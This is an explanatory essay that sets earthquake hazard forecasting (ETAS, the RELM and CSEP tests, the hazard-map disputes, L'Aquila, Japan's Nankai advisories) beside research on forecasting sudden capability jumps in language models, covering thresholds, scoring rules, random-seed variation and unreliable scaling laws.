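Experts often disagree about the inputs to a hazard estimate, such as the largest earthquake a fault can produce. Analysts then repeat the calculation with each plausible value, weight the results by how much they trust each value, and usually report the weighted average. The average alone doesn't show whether the experts agreed.

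### Odds that change with time

The simplest version of the method assumes that earthquakes arrive at a constant rate. Baker considers this good enough for most sites. The exception is a site where most of the hazard comes from a single fault with fairly regular earthquakes, and the time since its last earthquake is already longer than the average interval.

California's official forecasts, the Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecasts (UCERF), account for the time since the last earthquake on some faults. The second version, from 2008, did this for only six fault systems because there wasn't enough data for the others. It put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more within 30 years at 59% on the southern San Andreas Fault and 31% on the Hayward–Rodgers Creek system near San Francisco.

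The third version allowed a rupture to spread from one fault to another, as had happened in some recent earthquakes. This raised the estimated chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake somewhere in the state within 30 years from about 4.7% to 7%, and lowered the expected number of earthquakes near magnitude 6.7. Most of the difference came from the way the scientists modelled the faults, so an estimated probability can change considerably without any change in the actual danger.

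Researchers still haven't settled how much the chance of an earthquake on a fault depends on its past earthquakes. Rundle and colleagues compare the possible models to drawing balls from an urn, where some balls stand for an earthquake and the others for a quiet year. In the constant-rate model, each ball is put back after it is drawn, so the odds never change. In a long-memory model, every quiet year adds earthquake balls and every earthquake removes some, though not necessarily all, so several large earthquakes can come close together. Short stretches of simulated history from this model can look regular, random or clustered, so researchers can't tell from a list of six dates like Parkfield's which kind of fault produced it.

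Seismologists are on firmer ground in the days after a large earthquake. In the 1890s the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori found a simple rule for how aftershocks die away. In its modern form, the rate at time t after the main shock is

n(t) = K / (c + t)ᵖ

where K, c and p are constants that seismologists fit to the data. Since p is usually close to 1, there are about a tenth as many aftershocks per day after ten days as after one.

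The standard short-term model, ETAS (for "epidemic-type aftershock sequence"), applies this rule to every earthquake instead of only the main one:

λ(t) = μ + Σ k·exp[a(mᵢ − M₀)] / (t − tᵢ + c)ᵖ

The hazard rate λ(t) is the sum of a constant background rate, μ, and a contribution from each past earthquake, with magnitude mᵢ and time tᵢ. M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue, and k and a determine how many aftershocks an earthquake of a given size produces. Aftershocks trigger aftershocks of their own, which is why the model's name includes the word "epidemic".

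ETAS has no separate category for foreshocks. It draws the size of each new earthquake from the Gutenberg–Richter law, so a foreshock is just a small earthquake that happens to trigger a much larger one. One of the model's known faults is that an earthquake can only raise the rate of later ones, although real earthquakes also relieve stress. Even so, Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, report that agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted the model. Mousavi, Cattania and Beroza (2025), in *The pursuit of reliable earthquake forecasting*, report that purely statistical models like ETAS often outperform models based on the physics of stress and friction.

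A short-term forecast can show a large increase in risk while the risk stays small. Suppose an area has a 20% chance of a damaging earthquake in 30 years. At a constant rate, the chance in an ordinary week is about 1 in 7,000. If a swarm of small earthquakes raises the rate a hundredfold, the chance for that week becomes 1.4%. Officials who evacuated the area every time this happened would do so unnecessarily about 69 times out of 70, but it would be inaccurate to tell residents that the risk had not changed.

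### Forecasts filed in advance

Seismologists had learned from the failed precursors that a method can fit past earthquakes very well and still be useless. In the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) experiment, they therefore asked research groups to file forecasts before the earthquakes happened. The groups divided California and its surroundings into 7,682 cells, each about 10 kilometres across, and stated how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more they expected in each cell from 2006 to 2010. Larger earthquakes matter more, but the organisers expected only about two of magnitude 6 or more in those five years, too few for a test.

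The region had 31 such earthquakes, in 22 different cells. Lee, Turcotte and colleagues (2011), in *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test*, rescaled the forecasts to the same expected total number of earthquakes. A forecast with no skill would then give every cell a 0.29% chance. The best forecast gave the 22 cells that had earthquakes an average chance of 2.8%, which is about ten times the no-skill chance but still odds of about 34 to 1 against an earthquake.

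The most successful forecast was based on the smoothed locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more since 1981 and the assumption that larger ones would occur in the same places, according to the official evaluation by Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*.

The ranking of the other forecasts depended on the scoring rule. A forecast by Stefan Wiemer and Danijel Schorlemmer came second of seven on average probability but fifth on the likelihood score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. It ranked lower on the likelihood score because it had given a chance of about 1 in 6 million to a cell that had a magnitude 5 earthquake. If it had given that cell the no-skill value of 0.29%, it would have come second on both measures. Forecasters should be very reluctant to call something practically impossible, since one such mistake can outweigh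 a lot of good work elsewhere.

RELM's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), ran models automatically on its own computers. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of CSEP's largest test. Between 2007 and 2018, 27 models issued 51,625 next-day forecasts, and California had 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. Of the 21 models covered by most of the analysis, nine came within 20% of the total number of earthquakes, 15 got the pattern of locations about right, and all but one got the mix of magnitudes right.

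If the test assumes that earthquakes occur independently, only 2 of the 21 models pass on the number of earthquakes. With a wider range that allows for clustering, 20 pass. The wider range is the right one because earthquakes do cluster, but it also makes the test easier to pass.

The models were good at forecasting what follows a large earthquake but poor at warning of the large earthquake itself. In four major sequences, including the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010, every available forecast was too low on the day the largest earthquake struck. Each forecast came out at midnight and used only earlier earthquakes, so it gave a large one a low probability unless the area was already active. After three of the sequences began, more than 80% of the models matched the daily counts over the next two weeks, but after El Mayor–Cucapah the forecasts stayed too low for two days.

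Running the forecasts unattended also exposed a mistake in which one model forecast earthquakes at more than 4,000 times the rate its designers had published for it. Bayona and colleagues recommend reviewing the code.

### Machine learning against ETAS

Neural networks can find patterns that nobody thought to put into a formula, but their early results in earthquake forecasting were less impressive than they seemed. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with 13,000 parameters, published in *Nature*, that forecast where aftershocks would occur. Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo later got the same results with a model that had two parameters. The paper also reviews 141 papers on forecasting earthquakes with AI. About a third had no baseline, and most of the rest compared their models only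 with other machine-learning methods or with random earthquakes.

Stockman and colleagues found worse problems in a popular benchmark based on earthquakes in Japan. Its designers had removed November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, which excluded the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake, the largest ever recorded in the country. They had also alternated training and testing periods, so a network could train on aftershocks and then be tested on the weeks just before them. When Stockman and colleagues tested five neural models on Californian data in chronological order, none outperformed ETAS.

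A newer model combines the two approaches. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, gave a network the 20 most recent earthquakes and quantities calculated from ETAS. They tested it on an Italian sequence from 2016 and 2017 and on five Californian catalogues. It forecast the timing of earthquakes better than ETAS did, especially when it could also use small ones. It forecast their magnitudes no better than the Gutenberg–Richter law, which ignores recent history. That result fits the view that large earthquakes begin in the same way as small ones. The test used past earthquakes, so the gain in timing still needs to be checked on future ones.

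### The dispute over hazard maps

Researchers can test forecasts of moderate earthquakes within a few years. Hazard maps, which show the expected shaking across a country, depend on much rarer events, and some maps have performed badly. In May 2008 a magnitude 7.9 earthquake near Wenchuan, China, killed nearly 70,000 people in an area that an international map had marked as fairly low hazard. The fault moved slowly and had no record of an earthquake that large.

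The Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 was even more surprising, because Japan had some of the best data in the world. Official forecasts for that coast had assumed earthquakes no larger than about magnitude 8. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, a magnitude 9 earthquake like this one has 32 times the seismic moment of a magnitude 8, by Rundle and colleagues' formula. Seismic moment is the area of the fault that slips, multiplied by the distance it slips and the stiffness of the rock. The tsunami went over sea walls built for smaller waves, and more than 18,000 people died or went missing.

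Robert Geller, who had argued in 1997 that prediction was hopeless, now criticised the maps too. He wrote that every earthquake that had killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had struck where the official map showed a relatively low hazard. He thought the government should tell people that the whole country was at risk.

Short records make such surprises likely. If magnitude 9 earthquakes strike a coast once every thousand years on average, a 400-year record has a 67% chance of containing none. An analyst who then sets the maximum at the largest earthquake on record rules out magnitude 9 earthquakes, which matter most. Geologists had better evidence for Tohoku, having found sand that a tsunami carried far inland in 869, but officials hadn't yet acted on it.

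Defenders reply that critics misread the maps. If a map shows the shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, it should turn out too low at about a tenth of sites over that period, and critics who look only at places where a disaster has just happened will find those sites. Selecting cases after the event is the same error that spoiled the search for precursors. Defenders also argue that the Tohoku failure came from a wrong maximum magnitude and that the method would have worked with a better one. And engineers have to design for some level of shaking, which they would choose less carefully without the maps.

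The point about selection is correct, so a few famous disasters can't settle the matter. The defence of the method is less satisfying, because if every failure is blamed on an input, no earthquake can count against the method. People who rely on the map also need the inputs to be right.

A proper test would compare the map with shaking at many sites over a long time, because one site provides very little evidence. Suppose the map gives a site a 90% chance of going 50 years without shaking above a certain level. If the true rate of such shaking were double the map's, that chance would still be 81%. A thousand sites provide fewer than a thousand independent tests, because a single large earthquake shakes hundreds of them at once.

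In 2016 Edward Brooks, Seth Stein and Bruce Spencer compared Japan's official hazard maps with 510 years of recorded shaking. They first checked whether shaking had exceeded the mapped level at the fraction of sites the maps predicted. By that measure, the maps did worse than a map with the same hazard everywhere. But the official maps did better when the researchers measured how far the mapped shaking was from the strongest shaking at each site. The maps therefore contained information about which places shake hardest, even though their probabilities were inaccurate.

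### Building codes, L'Aquila and Japan

This kind of forecast works well for building codes, because a strong building protects people whenever the earthquake comes. American codes draw on the US Geological Survey's hazard maps, and many start from the level of shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 2,475 years. Insurers also use long-term estimates to set premiums, which doesn't require them to act at a particular moment either.

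Short-term probabilities are harder to use, as the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, showed. Small earthquakes had been shaking the city for months, and a local technician was alarming people with predictions based on radon. On 31 March, officials and scientists from a national risk commission met in the city. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television reporter that the situation was favourable because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. This claim had no scientific basis, because small earthquakes release far too little energy to prevent a large one, and a swarm of them raises the chance of a larger one. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

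In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecution argued that they had given false reassurance, and that this led some residents to stay indoors when they would normally have slept outside. Many news reports wrongly said that the scientists had gone to prison for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that decision in 2015.

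After the earthquake, the Italian government asked an international commission, led by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan, how officials should handle such situations. The commission found no reliable precursors. It recommended that governments publish regularly updated probabilities, test the models against future earthquakes, and decide in advance what to do at each level of probability. Mousavi and colleagues say the controversy prompted Italy to build a better system for forecasting aftershocks.

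Japan had gone further than any other country in planning around earthquake prediction. A 1978 law was based on the assumption that instruments would detect slow slip before a great earthquake in the Tokai region, south-west of Tokyo. The prime minister could then issue a warning that would stop trains and close businesses, but no prime minister ever did. In 2017 a government panel concluded that predictions reliable enough for such measures weren't possible, and Japan replaced the system with graded advisories for the whole Nankai Trough, the plate boundary that includes Tokai. Under the strongest advisory, the government asks people who wouldn't have time to escape a tsunami to evacuate for a week. Under a lower one, it asks everyone to check their supplies and escape routes but otherwise carry on as usual.

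Japan used the lower grade for the first time on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake at the western end of the trough. The risk estimate came from the worldwide record since 1904, in which six of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, about 1 in 240, were followed within a week by a nearby earthquake of magnitude 8 or more. The official estimate of a 70–80% chance of a great Nankai earthquake in 30 years implied a chance of about 1 in 1,100 in an ordinary week. The risk had therefore risen roughly fivefold but was still below half a percent. No great earthquake followed that week, which was the expected outcome in about 239 cases out of 240. A similar system for northern Japan issued its first advisory in December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori.

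The long-term Nankai estimate is less certain than it looked. In September 2025 the government's earthquake committee replaced a single figure of about 80% in 30 years with two ranges. One model uses the dates of past earthquakes and how far each one lifted the ground at a port on the island of Shikoku, and gives 60% to more than 90%. The other uses only the dates and gives 20–50%. Publishing both ranges shows the public how much the estimate depends on the choice of model.

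### What makes the method work

Hazard analysis relies on features of earthquakes that other subjects, including AI, may not share. The most useful is that small earthquakes are very common, which gives analysts enough events to estimate a rate and to test it. RELM produced test results in five years only because California has several magnitude 5 earthquakes a year.

Small earthquakes would be of little help in estimating how often large ones occur without a stable law connecting the two. The Gutenberg–Richter law is least certain for the largest earthquakes, which cause most of the damage, because there is little data on them and the maximum magnitude is partly a matter of judgement.

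The Earth's plates move at nearly the same speed from one century to the next, so old earthquake records still apply except where people have changed the conditions underground. Oklahoma used to have about two earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more a year. Then oil and gas companies began pumping large amounts of waste water into deep wells, and in 2015 the state had about 900. A hazard map based on the state's earlier history would have understated that rate by a factor of several hundred. The US Geological Survey responded by issuing separate one-year maps for such areas, because the hazard now depended on how much the companies chose to pump.

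## Scaling curves and repeated runs: what a capability jump is

Jumps in AI capability are harder to count than earthquakes because researchers still disagree about what a jump is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook from October, presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Researchers have offered three explanations for the same curve, in which small models score near chance and large ones score well, and each gives a forecaster something different to look for. Large models may be able to do something that small ones can't, the scoring rule may hide gradual progress, or luck may decide which training runs pick up the ability.

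### Thresholds

The debate began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected published results from several families of language models. The paper uses the definition of an emergent ability given earlier and calls the sudden rise above chance level a phase transition, physicists' term for changes such as water freezing.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots performance on eight tasks in which a model sees a few worked examples in its prompt but gets no extra training. Four came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers, and covered arithmetic, phonetic spelling, scrambled words and questions in Persian. The other four tested truthfulness, spatial concepts, academic knowledge and the meaning of words in context. The paper also lists techniques that only help large models, such as prompting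 a model to reason step by step. For each ability, it gives the scale at which the ability first appeared, measured in parameters and in the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Ability | Model family | Training operations | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
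| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher (DeepMind) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Word meanings (Word in Context) | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA (Google) | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Benefiting from written working on eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |

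Wei and colleagues warned that these numbers are not fixed. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. The training method matters too. In the last row of the table, researchers had trained the models to write out their working, which already helped a model with 40 million parameters. GPT-3 needed more than 4,000 times as many parameters to begin adding four-digit numbers without this help.

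The thresholds also depend on which model sizes developers trained. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, and models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better, so the threshold is known only to within a factor of 30 to 50. The thresholds also depend on how far above chance a score has to be. The table puts the threshold for three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, although the model of that size got only 8% of additions right.

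A forecast from a flat curve can be badly wrong, as the Word in Context test shows. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size when given a single example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, later scored well above chance when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers could not have told from its scores whether to expect success at the next size, at ten times the size, or never.

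The main weakness of thresholds as a forecasting tool is that researchers can identify one only after an ability has appeared. Before then, the performance curve is flat and looks the same whether the rise is near or far away. Wei and colleagues called the tasks that models still failed "prime candidates for future emergence", while accepting that some abilities might never appear. BIG-Bench alone had dozens of such tasks, and thresholds gave researchers no way to rank them.

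### Scoring rules

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers, as in the earlier example of ten-step problems. They started from the smooth fall in loss. If a model's average loss on each digit is L, it gets a digit right with probability p = exp(−L), so the chance of getting all n digits right, with independent mistakes, is

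pⁿ = exp(−nL)

For a ten-digit answer, this gives:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Loss per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from the top row to the bottom, but the share of perfect answers barely changes while the model goes from five wrong digits to two, and then jumps.

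Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 0.1% of problems right has about a 90% chance of getting none right in a test of 100, so the researcher records a zero and concludes that the ability is absent. The test would need about 3,000 problems to have a 95% chance of showing even one correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scores jumped for answers of four or five digits when only a perfect answer counted, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many digits had to be changed, added or deleted to correct them. They also generated more problems and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

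The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. A smooth line through four points does not rule out an abrupt change in so wide a gap. But the result does show that the smaller models were making progress that could not be seen in the usual score.

For other model families, they mostly had only published scores to work with. They looked for jumps in BIG-Bench using an "emergence score", which is high when the best and worst results are far apart but most steps between neighbouring model sizes are small. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of a jump. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the correct option first.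 That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses the two metrics, because popular metrics would account for many of the jumps anyway.

LaMDA provided a more direct test because its answers were public. On tasks where its multiple-choice score had jumped, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

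They also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a fixed cut-off, the same networks appeared to show a sudden jump in ability as size increased.

They also warn that researchers search through a large number of curves. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations, though they mistakenly put the total at about a million. Some of those curves will jump by chance, and people publish the ones that do, much as earthquake researchers reported the one well that had behaved oddly.

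Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, not that language models can't have such abilities. Schaeffer put it more strongly in a Stanford HAI interview, saying the mirage exists only "because of the programmers' choice of metric".

If scoring were the whole explanation, the jump would still happen, but forecasters could predict it. They could measure the chance of getting each digit right in small models, extend that trend to larger models, and convert the result into a score for whole answers.

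The conversion is fragile, though, because it assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. If a model gets 90% of the digits right in a set of ten-digit answers, the formula predicts that it will get 35% of whole answers right, but the actual figure could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It would be 0% if every answer contained exactly one mistake, and 90% if all the mistakes fell in the same tenth of the answers.

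Long tasks are even harder to forecast. On a task with 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds on 13% of attempts. At 99% it succeeds on 37%, and at 99.5% on 61%. To make a useful forecast for the whole task, a forecaster would have to predict the success rate per step to within a fraction of a percentage point.

### Jumps that remain

In a blog post replying to this argument, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that some jumps disappear under a score that gives partial credit, but argued that they still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but just as useless, and any partial credit for it would be arbitrary. The same applies to a computer program that has to run or a proof that has to be valid. For users, a rise from 11% to 82% in fully correct answers is a real change, even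 if the average number of wrong digits fell only from 2 to 0.2.

Wei also pointed to jumps that remain under a different metric. On the phonetic-spelling task, even the loss broke sharply from its earlier trend. On some BIG-Bench tasks, scores on several metrics that give partial credit still rose sharply at the same scale.

Wei and colleagues considered the scoring explanation in their original paper. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even among small models whose ordinary scores were stuck near chance. The scores had therefore hidden some progress, but the researchers still couldn't tell from the loss at what size the scores would rise. They also noted that jumps occur on tasks where the model only has to choose an answer, so the multiplying of many small errors can't fully explain them.

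Schaeffer and colleagues explain jumps on multiple-choice tests by the scoring rule, under which the score on a question flips from 0 to 1 when the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. This explains a jump on one question. But a whole benchmark jumps only if many questions flip at about the same model size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

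The most useful point for forecasters in Wei's reply is that a smooth score is very valuable if it can predict the all-or-nothing score, though he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Schaeffer took this up with another team in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They examined five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that a smooth score can still be hard to predict.

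The researchers measured how closely the result for a single question followed training compute at each stage of scoring. First, the language model gives a probability to every token it knows, including the correct answer. The scoring program then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Finally, it marks the model right if the correct option has the largest share.

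On one science benchmark, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer. After the rescaling, only about 40% did. Finally, marking each answer right or wrong reduced the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

Predictability is lost because accuracy also depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong option. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model is right. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it is wrong. Larger models usually give more probability to the correct option, but often more to the wrong ones too. In an invented example, a small model might give the correct option 0.02 and each wrong option 0.01, with the rest going to tokens that aren't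 options. A larger model might give the correct option 0.04 but one wrong option 0.05, so it gets the question wrong even though the correct option's probability has doubled.

These fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct one. The Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, did little to restore the relationship with compute because it also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer on each question, but leave open whether this would work. Those probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude even when the probability of the correct option is the same.

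So the choice of metric accounts for much of the sharpness in published curves, especially for long answers marked all or nothing, but for less of the unpredictability. A forecaster can remove a jump from the graph by changing the metric and still not know when people will be able to rely on the model.

### Chance

Most scaling curves have only one model at each size, so they can't show how much the scores depend on luck. Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models from hundreds of random seeds and argue that luck explains many of the jumps.

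Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote answers backwards and had hints marking the position of each digit, which makes it possible for them to learn a method that works at any length. For the counting task, the researchers trained models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. They varied the number of layers and the width of each layer, and trained 200 models of each size for addition and 250 for counting.

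At many model sizes, the scores on the longer problems fell into two clusters. Models that had learned a method that carried over to longer problems scored well, the others scored badly, and few landed in between. As the models grew, the share in the successful cluster rose gradually, and so did the average score of the successful models. But the most common score stayed low until success became more common than failure, and then it jumped.

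To see how this produces a jump, suppose a failed run scores 5%, a successful one scores 85%, and the chance of success rises from 10% to 90% over five model sizes.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Score of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 29% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 61% | 85% |
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 85% |

The average rises by 16 points at every step, but a laboratory that trains one model of each size doesn't see the average. It might get the results in the last column and conclude that the ability appears at size 4. If many laboratories ran the same experiment on this gradual trend, about 57% of them would see a single jump from failure to success, though not all at the same size. Another 41% would see at least one success followed by a failure at the next size, and 2% would see no change.

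Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the clusters came from the scoring rule, since their main score required a perfect answer. They switched to a continuous measure, the highest token loss in each problem, averaged over all problems. The scores still formed clusters. This is evidence that the scoring rule does not fully explain them, because if models were gradually getting better at each digit, we would expect some scores in the middle of a continuous scale.

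Their results also show a threshold. The smallest models all failed on the longer additions, and highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the networks reached three layers in one set of experiments, or two of the units that set their width in the other. On the counting task, models with one layer never managed the longer sequences, however wide they were, although they were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on. Zhao and colleagues call this threshold the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would usually overestimate it.

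Chance can even make larger models look worse. On the counting task, the average score fell and then rose as the networks got wider, because the share of successful models fell and then recovered. The scores of the successful models rose throughout.

### From toy tasks to language models

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They describe 80 of these restarts for each mixture, though an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

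When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. At more than 20%, all the models scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level in every run with the 10% mixture. A larger share of MMLU questions and a larger model therefore both raised the chance of scoring around 25% or higher.

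The clusters also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test on the smaller model with 10% MMLU data rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). In some cases the loss showed clusters that the ordinary score did not. But loss on the general training text had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so a developer watching only that number couldn't tell that some of the models had gained an ability and others hadn't.

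The ability was modest, however, since most of the jump was learning the format of the test. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, but models in the lower cluster scored close to zero because they didn't answer with one of the four letters. The restarts also shared nearly all of their original training, so they can't show how much a model's knowledge would vary if Alibaba trained it again from the beginning.

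Zhao and colleagues avoided that problem by training small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, which in English means moving the main auxiliary verb to the front. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb gets this wrong, but both rules gave the same answer on every question in the training data. With six layers, most of the 80 models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences where the rules differ, while some learned the wrong one and scored zero. With three layers, the models clustered around 70%, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently.

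*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found much less variation between seeds. It added nine new seeds at each of five sizes of the public Pythia models, and final accuracy on standard benchmarks was generally consistent across the seeds of each size. The only two outliers were among the largest models, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training.

The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. When van der Wal and colleagues compared individual answers from two models that differed only in their seed, the models' agreement beyond chance was about half the maximum possible. So the models had similar totals but answered partly different questions correctly. If a model has a 60% chance of learning to answer each of 1,000 unrelated questions, nearly every run will score between 57% and 63%. If a single rule determines all 1,000 answers and a model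 has a 60% chance of learning it, about 60% of runs will score 100% and the rest will score zero. Averaging over many questions therefore reduces the variation between runs only if the model learns the questions separately.

Baherwani and colleagues tested the Pythia models on one narrow skill, continuing a repeated sequence, and found that the random seed determined success or failure only at the smaller sizes. Chance may therefore matter most for abilities that are barely within a model's reach, which are the abilities at issue for a frontier developer. No developer has published hundreds of full training runs of a frontier model, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

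Probably no one could predict the outcome from a model's starting weights, either. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) quotes an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting weight by around one part in ten billion could have the same effect as replacing every weight with a new random value. Weather forecasters handle a similar problem by running their models many times and reporting in what share of runs it rains.

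### How often scaling is predictable

These explanations would be of limited practical interest if most abilities improved smoothly anyway. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this using results from an earlier project, whose researchers had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. They looked for tasks where performance followed a simple formula:

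y = a·exp(cx) + b

Here x is the loss on a fixed set of text, y is the score on the task, and a, b and c are constants.

The formula held for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. The other 28 fell into five groups. In the first, larger models did worse. In the second, scores rose and fell. In the third, they improved but with a lot of noise, and in the fourth they had no clear trend. Only the fifth, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling, had the flat start and steep rise of an emergent ability. So not all 28 tasks showed capability jumps, but a forecaster who relied on the formula would have trouble with all of them.

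Small changes to the experiment could change the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that a second project had also used. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean trend in the other. The projects differed in model design, prompt wording and the number of answer options. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's models showed no trend, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was visible in the other project, which covered a wider range.

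Even the text used to measure loss made a difference. On one reading test, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when the researchers measured loss on C4, but later when they measured it on computer code. A forecast can therefore depend on a choice unrelated to the ability itself.

The 39% shouldn't be taken as the share of all AI abilities that scale predictably. Even if the 46 tasks were a random sample, the 95% range would be about 26% to 54%. They were instead established benchmarks that happened to be in a widely used testing package, and several of them measure similar things. The models came from one project and were small by current standards. Lourie and colleagues say that the two projects may share unknown biases, and that better methods may make more tasks predictable. The finding that holds up best is their advice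 to check that a task scales predictably in one's own setting before relying on a forecast for it.

### What a forecaster should look for

A developer could find out which explanation applies to a jump by training many models just below it and many just above it, then scoring them all on a continuous measure. If the models below the jump were already improving steadily, the original scoring rule hid their progress. If they all failed in the same way and the ones above all succeeded, there is a real threshold between the two sizes. If both groups include clear successes and clear failures, the jump came at least partly from chance. On current evidence, a single jump can involve all three, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition task, which requires a minimum capacity, is scored all-or-nothing and depends heavily on luck.

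To find a capability threshold before any model crosses it, a forecaster needs a measurement that changes while scores are still at chance level. Some researchers look for this earlier change in pretraining loss, and others look for it inside the network.

If the scoring rule is responsible for a jump, developers can measure the ability more sensitively by using larger tests and giving partial credit. They can do this cheaply with the models they already have, so it makes sense to try it first. But they also have to show that the more sensitive score predicts success on the whole task, and the work on multiple-choice questions suggests that this is often harder.

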